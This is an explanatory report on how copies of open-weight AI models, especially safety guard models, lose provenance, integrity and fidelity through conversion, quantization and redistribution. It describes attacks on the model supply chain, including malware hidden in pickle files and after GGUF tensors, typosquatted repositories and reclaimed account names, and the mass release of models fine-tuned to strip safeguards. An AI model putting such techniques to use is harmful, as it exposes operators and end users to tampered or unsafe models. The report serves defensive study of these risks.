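# Provenance and integrity of AI model weights redistributed through unofficial mirrors

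## What is in a released model, and what can differ in a copy

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. Developers usually publish on a hub, a website that hosts model files, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. Other people also upload there in large numbers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, by the security researcher Düzgün (2026), reports a scan of 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026.

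Some repositories come from a model's developer. Others hold a copy that someone else converted to a different file format, compressed, or uploaded again. Any such copy is an unofficial mirror, even if it is identical to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own machines typically use a compressed version, usually from a third party, rather than the developer's full-size files.

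Compressing a model is useful because the compressed version fits on a laptop and the original often does not. However, the developer's tests and documentation describe the original files, not the ones the user runs. If the model is used for safety, someone should check that the copy still does what the developer specified, but it is often unclear who is responsible for doing so. What to check depends on what the files contain.

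### The parts of a repository

A repository is a folder whose past versions the hub keeps. Each saved change, or commit, has its own identifier. jifengwu2k's *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) lists the usual contents: weight files and an index to them, a few small configuration files, the tokenizer, a README and sometimes Python code.

The weights take up nearly all the space. They are stored in tensors, which are arrays of numbers, each with a name and a shape. In the sample configuration that jifengwu2k prints, the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and represents each one with 4,096 numbers, so the tensor holding those representations contains about 131 million numbers. The model also has 32 layers, each with its own tensors. Large models are split across several files, and the index records which file holds each tensor. An example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* splits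 29 gigabytes across six files.

Running a model takes code as well as weights. A tensor's name is only a convention until code interprets it, and for well-known designs that code is not in the repository. The file config.json gives the model's type and dimensions, and the user's software (often transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models) supplies the matching code. The library builds a model with those dimensions, normally filled with random numbers, then replaces those numbers with the published weights. Other programs for running models have their own implementation of each design, which must match the original in tensor names, memory layout and much else. A correct port often needs tests that compare the raw outputs of the two implementations, according to jifengwu2k, so a copy can run incorrectly even if every number in it is right.

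When a model's design is too new for the library, the repository may include its own Python files. The library downloads and runs these files only if the user turns on an option named trust_remote_code. Hugging Face advises users who do this to tie the download to a specific commit, because the code may change later.

Before text reaches the weights, the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The numbering is arbitrary, but the model learned only that numbering, so a copy with a damaged vocabulary file would look up the wrong row of the weights for every token it misnumbers.

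A chat model also needs a chat template, a small program shipped with the model that turns a conversation into one continuous text, because the model only continues a sequence of tokens. The template inserts markers where each speaker's turn begins or ends. These markers differ between models, even closely related ones. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, both trained from the same base model. Mistral's template puts instruction markers around the user's message, while Zephyr's labels each turn with the speaker's role. According to the same page, the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. Smaller errors can also cause problems: a duplicate start-of-text marker can lower quality, and if the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

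The last component is the model card, a page that describes the model's origin, use, tests and limits. On Hugging Face it is the README file, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that a block of metadata at the top can name the base model a copy derives from. The uploader normally fills in this metadata. The card has no effect on the model's output, so a model can work perfectly with an entirely wrong card or be broken despite an accurate-looking one.

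### Three file formats

Most questions about copies depend on what the file format can hold. The oldest of the three formats relevant here is pickle, Python's general way of saving objects, which PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, adopted as its default for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out to rebuild the saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows that these instructions can import and call functions, so opening the file can run a stranger's code. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits still described major frameworks' use of pickle as pervasive.

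Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace it. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a simple layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. Everything after the header is raw numbers, so there is nothing to execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that Trail of Bits audited the library before it became the default format, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* adds that Hugging Face handed the project to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. The word "safe" refers only to loading. Weights that someone has altered to misbehave load from a safetensors file just as unaltered ones do, and the format places no restrictions on any Python files in the same folder.

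GGUF packs a whole model into one file for local use. The llama.cpp project, which makes a program for running language models on ordinary computers, introduced it in August 2023, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. The parts come in a fixed order:

1. The header opens with the letters GGUF, then gives the format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
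2. The metadata is a list of named values. It covers what config.json covers in an ordinary repository, and it also holds the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template.
3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position.
4. After some padding come the weights themselves.

(The format's specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, counts the metadata as part of the header. The order is the same.)

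A GGUF file contains the configuration, tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights, so whoever makes a GGUF copy rewrites all of them. The converter renames the tensors and, for some model architectures, rearranges the numbers inside them. According to ggml, tokenization with the embedded vocabulary may be less accurate than with the original tokenizer. If the developer later corrects a faulty chat template in the original repository, every existing GGUF file keeps the old one until somebody rebuilds the file or edits its metadata.

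Under the specification, the weights should be "close or identical" to the original. Differences come mainly from quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The format has optional fields for the source model, its web address and the name of the person who quantized it. It has no field for the software build that produced the file. Liu and Tsai identify that build as one of the things a third party would need to repeat the conversion.

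### Safety models, and one imaginary example

"Safety model" here means either a guard model or a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. A guard model classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe for another system. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes guards as a common safety layer that does not rely on the main model to behave safely.

Refusals are fragile in open-weight models because people remove them on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models have been fine-tuned (trained further) specifically to disable their safeguards. An operator who installs a guard, by contrast, wants it to work, and is more likely to be harmed by a bad copy than to look for one.

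Meta's model card *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a guard model with 12 billion weights. The model takes a prompt or an answer as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with codes for any of 14 hazard categories that apply. An operator can place it before the main model, after it, or both.

A guard model's verdict depends on more than its weights. For Llama Guard 3, an earlier version, the template that wraps each message also lists the hazard categories, as Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes, so part of the policy is ordinary text that anyone can edit. The verdict can also depend on a threshold. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* takes the probability at the first output token as the score for "unsafe" and compares it with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a rounding error that moves a score from 0.98 to 0.94 doesn't change the verdict, but one that moves it from 0.52 to 0.48 lets the message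 through. A copy could therefore stay close to the original on average and still differ on the borderline cases for which an operator wants a guard.

Suppose a laboratory releases a guard model called Wicket on a hub at full precision, with 16 bits for each of its 8 billion weights, or about 16 gigabytes in safetensors files. The laboratory measured how often these files catch harmful messages and how often they raise a false alarm, and reported both rates on the model card. A volunteer converts Wicket to a GGUF file with 4-bit weights, about 5 gigabytes, and uploads it under their own account. Two other people copy the volunteer's file to two other hubs. A small company with a homework chatbot for children finds one of these copies and uses it to screen the children's messages.

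This example is realistic. Its sizes are close to those of a real guard model with 8 billion weights, which takes 16 gigabytes to load at 16 bits per weight and 5.3 at 4 bits (AMAImedia, *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B NOESIS AWQ INT4*, 2026). An unrelated account, tengsnake, hosts a 4-bit copy of Llama Guard 4 (*Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4*), and another, project-free-llama, offers the model under its original name (*Llama Guard 4 12B*).

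QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard Gen 0.6B GGUF* closely resembles the volunteer's upload. It is a set of conversions, from 2 to 8 bits, of a small guard model by the Qwen team, and its page showed 584 downloads in a month. The page has one line stating that llama.cpp produced the files, followed by the original model card, including its claim of state-of-the-art results on safety benchmarks. Those results are for the original model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* asks uploaders of quantized versions to document differences in performance, and this page gives none. The card's sample code also loads Qwen's own files instead of the GGUF ones. That code searches the model's reply for a line beginning "Safety:" and returns no label if it finds none, so an operator using it would get no verdict from a copy that drifted from the expected wording.

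### Provenance, integrity and behavioural fidelity

The homework company could ask three questions about its file. Provenance is who made the file, from what source and by what steps. Integrity is whether the file has changed since some stated point. Behavioural fidelity is how closely its outputs match those the original would give. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

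Whether a copy has integrity depends on the "stated point" from which changes are measured. No 4-bit copy of Wicket can pass if that point is the laboratory's release, because quantization rewrites the weights. A copy on another hub can easily pass if the point is the volunteer's upload. The word "unmodified" on a model's page may refer to either point.

Suppose the volunteer is well known and cryptographically signs the file, and the company's download matches it bit for bit. This establishes the file's provenance and its integrity since the upload. But if the conversion dropped half the hazard categories from Wicket's template, the guard will pass messages that the original would have stopped, even though the signature is still valid. Liu and Tsai note that a signature on a quantized file ties it to whoever holds the key but doesn't show whether the file is faithful to its source. Hugging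 Face similarly says that signed commits guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

A file can also change without affecting the model's behaviour. Düzgün explains that programs that run GGUF files read only the parts the header points to, so extra bytes after the last tensor have no effect on the model. A copy with extra bytes will fail any comparison with the volunteer's version, but Wicket's verdicts will stay the same. The bytes can still be dangerous, since attackers have hidden programs there. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly. Honest work can also produce a mismatch. When Liu and Tsai changed one setting in the build of the quantization software, the resulting file had different bytes, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose by only 0.06%. This suggests that general quality held up, though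 perplexity does not measure a guard's borderline verdicts.

Now suppose the copy on one of the other hubs is identical to the volunteer's file and works well, but its page gives a false history, crediting the laboratory and omitting the volunteer. The company may never notice the error, and if the volunteer announces a bug in that batch of conversions, it will have no way of knowing that the warning applies to its file. An accurate provenance record can also become outdated. If the volunteer replaces the file under the same name, a careful record of the first version no longer describes the file that new users download.

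An exact copy of a model also makes the original's mistakes. On Meta's in-house test of model answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe answers in English and 43% across seven other languages. It wrongly flagged 11% of safe answers in English and 3% in the other languages. A faithful copy should score about the same, and a copy that caught more unsafe answers might still depart from what Meta specified, particularly if it also raised more false alarms.

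Fidelity is also the hardest of the three for the company to check. Once someone has published a fingerprint of the right file, checking a copy against it takes seconds. The most direct way to compare behaviour is to run Wicket at full precision next to the copy, but the company may well have chosen the 4-bit file because it had no machine that could hold the original.

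## How copies spread between hubs, registries and national platforms

Two strangers copied a volunteer's 4-bit file of Wicket to other hubs, and the homework company got the model from one of those copies. Real models spread in much the same way, and people copy them for different reasons.

Hardware is an obvious reason people copy models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey of people who publish models on Hugging Face and people who use them. Among the users, 40.3% rated a model's size as critical when choosing one, the highest share for any criterion. Copies also help people who have trouble reaching the original. Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, and a download of tens of gigabytes is slow on a poor connection anywhere. Some developers require users to accept a licence or ask permission before downloading, and a copy under another account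 often has no such requirement. Governments may want models on platforms they control. Some people also keep copies because a developer can delete a repository at any time.

The reason for copying affects what the copy contains. Making a smaller model requires changing the weights, but a copy made only for faster downloads, or as a backup in case the original is deleted, can be identical to the original. Anyone who has the original's hashes (short fingerprints of its files) can check such a copy against them.

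### Copying within Hugging Face

Anyone with a Hugging Face account can upload a model, and copying an existing one is even easier. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* describes a menu item that duplicates a whole repository almost instantly. By default, the duplicate keeps the model's name and changes only the owner's. The hub squashes all earlier commits into one, so the duplicate loses the model's history. If Wicket's model card gave test results for a particular commit, the duplicate would have the same card but not that commit. Downloading the files and uploading them again also loses the history. Copying the repository manually with Git, the version-control software the hub uses, preserves it but takes more work.

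The licence and the name of the base model carry over to the copy if the developer recorded them in the README, which is copied with the other files. The new owner can edit this information afterwards.

The duplication menu item doesn't work on gated models or on models whose author has turned duplication off. Someone with access to the files can still upload a copy by hand, though the licence may not allow it.

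Like a GGUF file, a duplicate also misses the developer's later corrections until its owner copies them over.

### Volunteer converters and the Ollama registry

A few accounts do a large share of model conversions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) profiles several of them. The account mradermacher describes itself as a team and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. RichardErkhov is a student in Cyprus whose account holds more than 26,000 models. Three people run tensorblock, an automated conversion service, and about 4,000 members of mlx-community convert models for Apple's chips. Converters take their source files from public repositories, and 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination with the people who had published them, so the laboratory that built a model might never learn that a converted copy exists.

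Nobody can test 26,000 models by hand, and the registries that Patodiya examined for *Broken on Arrival* (2026) gave users no record of a functional test, either on their pages or in the files' metadata.

One of those registries belongs to Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, which uses llama.cpp internally. Patodiya cites an internet-wide measurement that found 155,423 Ollama installations reachable from the public internet. The total number of installations must be higher, since a program on a home laptop normally isn't reachable from outside. Ollama has an official library, and users can also publish models under their own account names. "Official" means only that the file is in Ollama's own library, not that the model's developer made or tested it.

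Patodiya ran 305 files from this library, all versions of models that can write code, on programming tasks. Seven failed almost completely. Patodiya then rebuilt five of the seven by compressing the developers' weights, and every tensor matched. An ordinary compression method had therefore stopped these five models from working, not tampering or a faulty transfer. The five files were byte-for-byte identical when Patodiya downloaded them again two months later.

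The other two failures were copies of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Patodiya did not rebuild them, because Meta keeps the original weights behind a licence gate, and their fault remains unexplained. Ollama's users can download the copies without passing that gate, so here it hindered checking the copies more than using them.

Patodiya's data also show how slowly a correction spreads. In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp found that many older GGUF files lacked a field describing how to split text before tokenizing it. Without the field, the program uses a default that the maintainers called wrong "in almost all cases". They fixed the converter, but the fix did not change files already published. In August 2026, 26 of the 305 files still lacked the field. Fourteen of them worked anyway. The other twelve, all versions of one small coding model, scored badly at every level of compression and even without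 compression. Patodiya could not establish whether the missing field was the cause.

### Chinese hubs and download proxies

Alibaba's ModelScope is a separate hub with its own files and accounts. Alibaba's Qwen team publishes both there and on Hugging Face, so a model on ModelScope can be the developer's own release, but it can also be a stranger's upload. A laboratory that owns its name on Hugging Face doesn't automatically own it on ModelScope, and a user who recognises the name may not realise this. Malicious copies also spread between hubs, as when a malware campaign built on fake Qwen2 models reached ModelScope.

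A download proxy such as hf-mirror fetches files from Hugging Face when users request them, so nobody has to upload copies to it. Users change one setting so that their software contacts the proxy instead of Hugging Face. The proxy sometimes keeps a temporary copy of a file for later requests. A proxy that doesn't tamper with what it passes on keeps Hugging Face's repository names, commits and hashes, so it preserves more information about a model's origin than most other ways of copying it. It also stays up to date without any work by volunteers.

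Users have to trust the proxy's operator. The proxy delivers both the file and the hash that the user's software checks it against, so a dishonest operator could replace both. The user could detect the substitution by checking the file against a hash obtained some other way, for example from a colleague abroad. If the user downloads a gated model with their Hugging Face access token, the proxy also receives the token.

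Users can't always tell that a site is a proxy. One anonymous proxy serves Hugging Face's documentation with its own address in place of Hugging Face's throughout, even in the instructions for checking which account the user has logged in to. This may only be an automatic find-and-replace, but a newcomer arriving from a search engine could easily mistake the proxy for the real hub.

### National platforms and company stores

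India's government runs a platform called AIKosh for datasets and models. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that AIKosh launched on 6 March 2025 and that the aims of the wider IndiaAI Mission include "tech sovereignty".

Uploading a model to AIKosh takes more steps than uploading one to Hugging Face. According to AIKosh's user manual, a contributor logs in through a government identity service and must belong to a registered organisation. An administrator of that organisation reviews each model before publication, and then the platform's own team reviews it. However, AIKosh's *Terms of Use* state that the platform "does not actively pre-screen Content" and disclaim any warranty that a model is accurate, secure or free of viruses. The manual doesn't explain what the reviewers look at. Both documents could be right if the reviewers mostly check whether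 the contributor has filled in the page properly.

Contributors to AIKosh can upload files by hand, send them by secure file transfer, connect their own servers, or import a model from Hugging Face or GitHub. For a Hugging Face import, the contributor enters the repository's name, and AIKosh fetches the licence, tags and documentation, along with a redirection link. The model's files seem to stay on Hugging Face. The import form has no field for a commit, so the link presumably leads to whatever the repository holds when someone clicks it, which may differ from what the reviewers approved. An import from GitHub takes the latest version of the main branch by default.

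According to the manual, a model's page displays its authors, licence, host, model type, source organisation, sector and uploader. There is no field for a commit, a file hash or a base model. Contributors who upload by hand choose the licence from a menu that includes "Other" and "NA". They can also link a model to others on the platform, but under the terms such links do not imply verification by AIKosh.

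A careful contributor can still state a model's origin in the free-text description. BharatGen's page for AyurParam, a model for questions about traditional Ayurvedic medicine, names the exact model it was fine-tuned from. The same page lists the file size as 0. A person can read the description, but software tracing every model derived from a faulty base model would have to interpret thousands of such paragraphs.

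A model hosted in India may come from elsewhere. AIKosh's *Large-Scale Multilingual Training Datasets for Large Language Models* announces a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 4, released together with Meta and the Indian company Sarvam AI. Indian states have begun to build platforms as well, including Telangana's TGDeX. TGDeX's *AI Models* describes pages that show a model's uploader, licence, file type and total size.

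Many companies keep private stores of the models they use, partly so that a deletion elsewhere can't break their products. JFrog sells software for this purpose. When a customer uploads a Hugging Face model by hand, JFrog's *Migrate Remote Repositories* recommends entering the Git commit as the model's identifier, which would let the customer find the exact source years later. But the instructions require only a unique identifier, so the commit isn't recorded unless an employee enters it.

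Most users don't seem worried about losing this information. In the survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 16% of model publishers named hidden or undocumented upstream models as a concern, compared with 6.3% of model users. Publishers were also the ones who cared about the base model when choosing what to build on, and 48.8% of them rated its disclosure as critical.

### How many copies there are

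The most detailed count, by 10a Labs, covers only "uncensored" models, whose makers have deliberately removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts, which produced 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted these into categories and rejected 30.3% as false positives. The rest dated from January 2024 to early March 2026 and included 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed redistributions, which are copies that someone converted to a format such as GGUF without doing the uncensoring themselves.

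Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varies widely. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of these, or more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to about 1.9. Many originals may have no copies.

Copying is much more concentrated than production. Of the at least 1,055 producers, 61% published a single model. Three accounts, mradermacher (2,905 copies), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364), made 52% of all copies.

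10a Labs argues from these numbers that removing an original does little to make a model unavailable. The copies sit under other accounts, in other formats and partly on other registries such as Ollama's, and no single company controls them all. This seems right for popular models, which are the ones people copy, but less clearly so for a model that nobody had copied before its removal. 10a Labs also says that the 936 conversions by Triangle104, whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection, persist as further copies elsewhere. This is plausible, but the report doesn't count how many of the 936 can still be found.

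The same data suggest that action against the converters would have more effect. Triangle104 alone accounted for 11% of the copies in the sample. People also seem to build mostly on converted copies. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 43% mention Ollama in their README, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

The report's exact figures are uncertain. The error rate of GPT-5's classifications is unknown because no human checked a sample. The report counts repositories, not distinct sets of weights, so it can count one model twice if it appears in two formats. It also leaves out ModelScope, Gitee (another Chinese platform) and private downloads, so the true number of copies is probably higher.

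The ratio of 2.4 also can't be generalized to all models. Uncensored models attract people who want to run them privately on their own machines, and those people need small files. A guard model for businesses may attract fewer converters. Figures for redistribution as a whole are scarce, but the uncensored sample is clearly a small part of it. RichardErkhov's account alone holds more than three times as many models as there are copies in the sample, and only 364 of the sample's copies are his.

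When a laboratory withdraws a safety model, the remaining copies are a problem even if nobody means any harm. If the laboratory discovered that Wicket misses a category of dangerous messages, it could withdraw the model in minutes. But the volunteer's conversion and the two copies of it would stay online, and the homework company would go on using one of them.

### When a name leads to the wrong copy

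Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's name and the model's name, separated by a slash. A duplicate keeps the model's name by default, so the owner's name is often the only visible difference between an original and a copy.

Names that look like famous ones are easy to register. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of software registries, attributes such lookalikes to permissive naming rules, citing the example of an account called "qooqle-bert", with q in place of g. In 2025, researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded and identified 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes. On closer inspection, 10.4% of these, or about 160 models, had suspicious or harmful characteristics. The researchers also examined 127,011 organisation names, found 302 that resembled others, and judged 4.8% of those to be explicitly malicious. They reported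 the suspicious cases to Hugging Face.

The larger number overstates the danger, because most similar names are probably not meant to deceive. But the comparison covered only imitations of the 100 most popular models, so it would have missed a fake version of a specialised guard model like Wicket.

A lookalike repository can appear genuine to users who check a model's documentation and popularity, as many do. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, its makers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The repository had 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours and was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated these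 figures.

Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explains that after an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Software that fetches the model by name will then download the new account holder's files.

If the organisation just deletes its account, users at least get an error message until someone takes the name. The risk is greater if it first transferred its models to another account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face allows such transfers when the person making them has the necessary rights in both organisations (*Repository Settings*). It then redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so users notice nothing and have no reason to update their software. If a stranger later registers the old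 name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's version without any visible failure.

Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that offered Hugging Face models whose original owners no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each service, uploaded a harmless demonstration of an attack, and gained access to the machines that ran the model. They also found reusable names in Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, and in thousands of open-source projects. A customer of these services could receive a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. AIKosh's redirection links might carry the same risk if the platform doesn't check whether a linked repository has changed owners.

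Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. In September 2025, the two researchers still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

Hugging Face's policy is hard to establish. In a 2026 forum thread, *How to change your username*, a user who isn't on Hugging Face's staff collected the available evidence. Renaming a single repository creates a redirect, according to the hub's documentation, but the user found no public rule on whether, or for how long, an organisation's old name redirects after a change. GitHub, which hosts software, has a published rule. When an account changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old address of any public repository that people had cloned more than 100 times in the previous week, according to its *Username reference*. A similar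 rule for deleted accounts on model hubs would protect the most popular models, but a guard model with a few dozen users would fall below the threshold.

Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit along with the name, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend. The stranger's repository wouldn't contain that commit, so the download would fail instead of delivering the wrong model. The homework company could do this with its copy of Wicket, but the commit would come from the uploader's repository. It would guarantee that the company keeps getting the same file, but wouldn't show whether that file came from the laboratory.

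## What conversion and quantization do to the weights

A volunteer who wants a small copy of Wicket would normally run two programs from the llama.cpp project. The first converts the laboratory's safetensors files, configuration and tokenizer into one GGUF file with 16 bits per weight. The second converts that file into a smaller, quantized one. The manual for the second program, *quantize*, links to a Hugging Face page that makes quantized files "without any setup", so an uploader doesn't need to understand either step.

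### From the checkpoint to a 16-bit file

The developer's saved weights, or checkpoint, usually have 16 bits per weight already, so the conversion program mostly copies them. It may still round some, because there are two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and float16. Qwen trained its Qwen3 models in bfloat16, which covers a far wider range of magnitudes than float16 but keeps fewer significant digits. Converting bfloat16 to float16 rounds the smallest weights, some of them to zero. This loss is normally tiny compared with the loss from quantization.

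Renaming and rearranging the tensors leaves more room for mistakes. llama.cpp's guide for adding support for a new model includes a procedure for comparing the converted model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) with the original's. According to the guide, even models that llama.cpp already supports can have small mismatches, which may come from llama.cpp, the conversion script or the original model's code. Someone who later converts another model of the same design can easily skip this comparison.

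The quantizer should start from the 16-bit file. A volunteer who has only someone else's 4-bit copy can turn on an option to quantize it again, but the manual warns that this can "severely reduce quality", because the second rounding starts from numbers the first has already distorted.

### Scales and codes

The quantizer divides each tensor into short blocks and replaces the weights in a block with small whole numbers, or codes. It also stores a scale for the block, and the program that runs the model multiplies the two:

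weight ≈ scale × code

With 4 bits there are 16 possible codes, so a block can hold at most 16 different values, evenly spaced. Some types also store a minimum for each block:

weight ≈ minimum + scale × code

The minimum helps when a block's weights don't centre on zero. If they run from −0.3 to 1.2, for example, a minimum of −0.3 and a scale of 0.1 let the 16 codes cover exactly that range.

The following simplified example has eight weights, one scale and no minimum. The codes run from −8 to 7. The largest weight is 0.70, so a scale of 0.100 gives it the highest code. Each of the other codes is the weight divided by 0.100, rounded to the nearest whole number. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with a scale of 0.101. "Restored" is the scale times the code, which is the number the model uses, and "error" is the restored value minus the original weight.

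| Weight | Code (0.100) | Restored | Error | Code (0.101) | Restored | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.700 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 7 | 0.707 | 0.007 |
| −0.410 | −4 | −0.400 | 0.010 | −4 | −0.404 | 0.006 |
| 0.120 | 1 | 0.100 | −0.020 | 1 | 0.101 | −0.019 |
| 0.352 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.048 | 3 | 0.303 | −0.049 |
| −0.580 | −6 | −0.600 | −0.020 | −6 | −0.606 | −0.026 |
| 0.030 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.030 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.030 |
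| −0.251 | −3 | −0.300 | −0.049 | −2 | −0.202 | 0.049 |
| 0.190 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 2 | 0.202 | 0.012 |

The sum of the squared errors is 0.006605 with the first scale and 0.006968 with the second, a difference of about 5%. But two of the eight codes have changed. The fourth weight divided by 0.100 is 3.52, which rounds to 4, and divided by 0.101 it is 3.49, which rounds to 3. A 1% change in the scale moved its restored value from 0.400 to 0.303. (This is also how two honest conversions can differ in their bytes, since a tiny difference in arithmetic can lead the quantizer to a different scale.)

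The original eight weights take 128 bits. The codes take 32, and a 16-bit scale brings the total to 48, or 6 bits per weight. Longer blocks use fewer bits per weight because more weights share each scale. In ggml, the library that llama.cpp uses for its arithmetic, the common 4-bit type Q4_K has blocks of 32 weights, and eight blocks form a super-block of 256. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit minimum, and the super-block has two 16-bit numbers, one that multiplies the scales and one that multiplies the minimums. The total is 4.5 bits per weight.

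The 2-bit type, Q2_K, has four codes, which divide a block's range into three steps. 4-bit codes divide it into fifteen, so Q2_K's steps are five times as wide for the same range. Q2_K partly compensates by using shorter blocks of 16 weights, which tend to have narrower ranges.

### The search for a scale

Choosing the scale from the largest weight, as in the example, is quick but often not best. For Q4_K, ggml first divides the block's range by 15. It then tries 21 starting scales, from a fourteenth to a sixteenth of the range. For each one, it rounds the weights to codes, calculates the scale and minimum that best fit those codes, and adds up the errors, counting errors on large weights for more. It keeps the scale and minimum with the lowest total error. Finally, it rounds the chosen scales and minimums to 6 bits and recalculates every code to match.

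Other programs write the same quantization types using a simpler search. The documentation of *rlx gguf*, a GGUF library for the Rust programming language, describes a search based on each block's minimum and maximum, with quality "a notch below" llama.cpp's. Its files are valid GGUF, so any program that reads the format can open them.

### The importance matrix

The search described so far uses only the weights. But each weight multiplies an input, so the effect of a rounding error is the error times that input. An error of 0.01 matters much more on a weight whose input is usually near 50 than on one whose input is usually near zero.

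A converter can estimate how much each weight matters by running the 16-bit model on a sample text, called calibration text, and recording the inputs that reach each tensor. llama.cpp sums the squares of each input's values to get an importance score. All the weights in a tensor that multiply the same input share one score. During quantization, ggml multiplies each weight's squared error by a factor that grows with its score, so the search for scales favours those that are more accurate for weights with large inputs.

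In the example above, suppose that the second weight, −0.410, has an importance of 10 and the others have 1. The weighted total is then 0.007505 for a scale of 0.100 and 0.007292 for 0.101, so the search would choose 0.101. The second weight has the same code at both scales. Only the fourth and seventh weights change codes, and their errors stay about the same size, while the first and fifth weights become less accurate.

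The scores depend on the calibration text and, slightly, on the computer used to calculate them. Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's importance matrix from the same text and model. The new scores typically differed from the published ones by about 0.005%, but quantizing with them changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

llama.cpp's manual calls an importance matrix "highly recommended", but for most types it is optional. According to Patodiya, the program refuses to make its very smallest types without one and deliberately exempts Q2_K and the 3-bit types Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L.

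### What a label such as Q4_K_M means

A label such as Q4_K_M names a recipe that assigns a type to each tensor. The rules are in whisper.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, a copy of llama.cpp's code inside a related speech-recognition project. Under Q4_K_M, most tensors get the 4-bit type Q4_K, and the tensor that produces the final scores for each token gets 6 bits. The attention layers' "value" tensors and the feed-forward layers' "down" tensors also get 6 bits, but only in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth, and every third layer in between, which is 16 layers in a 32-layer model. Small tensors that normalize values between layers stay unquantized. Llama 3.1 8B averages 4.89 bits per weight under Q4_K_M.

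The rules have exceptions for particular designs and sizes, and one of them can make a label quite misleading. Q2_K needs rows whose length is a multiple of 256, and the quantizer substitutes a larger type if a tensor doesn't fit. Patodiya found that the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B that Ollama labels as 2-bit and 3-bit use between 5.4 and 5.9 bits per weight, because the model has rows of 896 weights.

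The recipe behind a label also changes over time. An early llama.cpp revision, *Quantization imrovements for k_quants*, gave more bits to some tensors in the first two layers under several existing labels, so files made before and after the change have the same label. For a Llama 2 model at Q2_K, perplexity fell from 6.82 to 6.67 while the file grew by only half a percent. Publishers can also choose each tensor's quantization type themselves. In each of three Qwen3.5 models, Liu and Tsai found 75 to 100 tensors whose types differed from the standard recipe, although the model cards listed only "Q4_K_M".

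A few uploaders document details that a label such as "Q2_K" does not convey. The page for *Kimi-K3 GGUF* (2026), a 2-bit conversion of a very large model, gives the source commit, the type of each group of tensors and the number of scales tried in the search. The uploader also reports using no importance matrix.

### Exact conversions that don't work

A small model quantized with a low-bit recipe and no importance matrix can fail at programming, as some in Ollama's library did. Patodiya tested 305 files from the library, and seven failed: four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and two of Llama 3.2 1B. On the full HumanEval+ test, a set of 164 short Python tasks, six of the seven solved none and the other solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights. The sample had 48 such files, so about one in seven of them was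 useless for programming.

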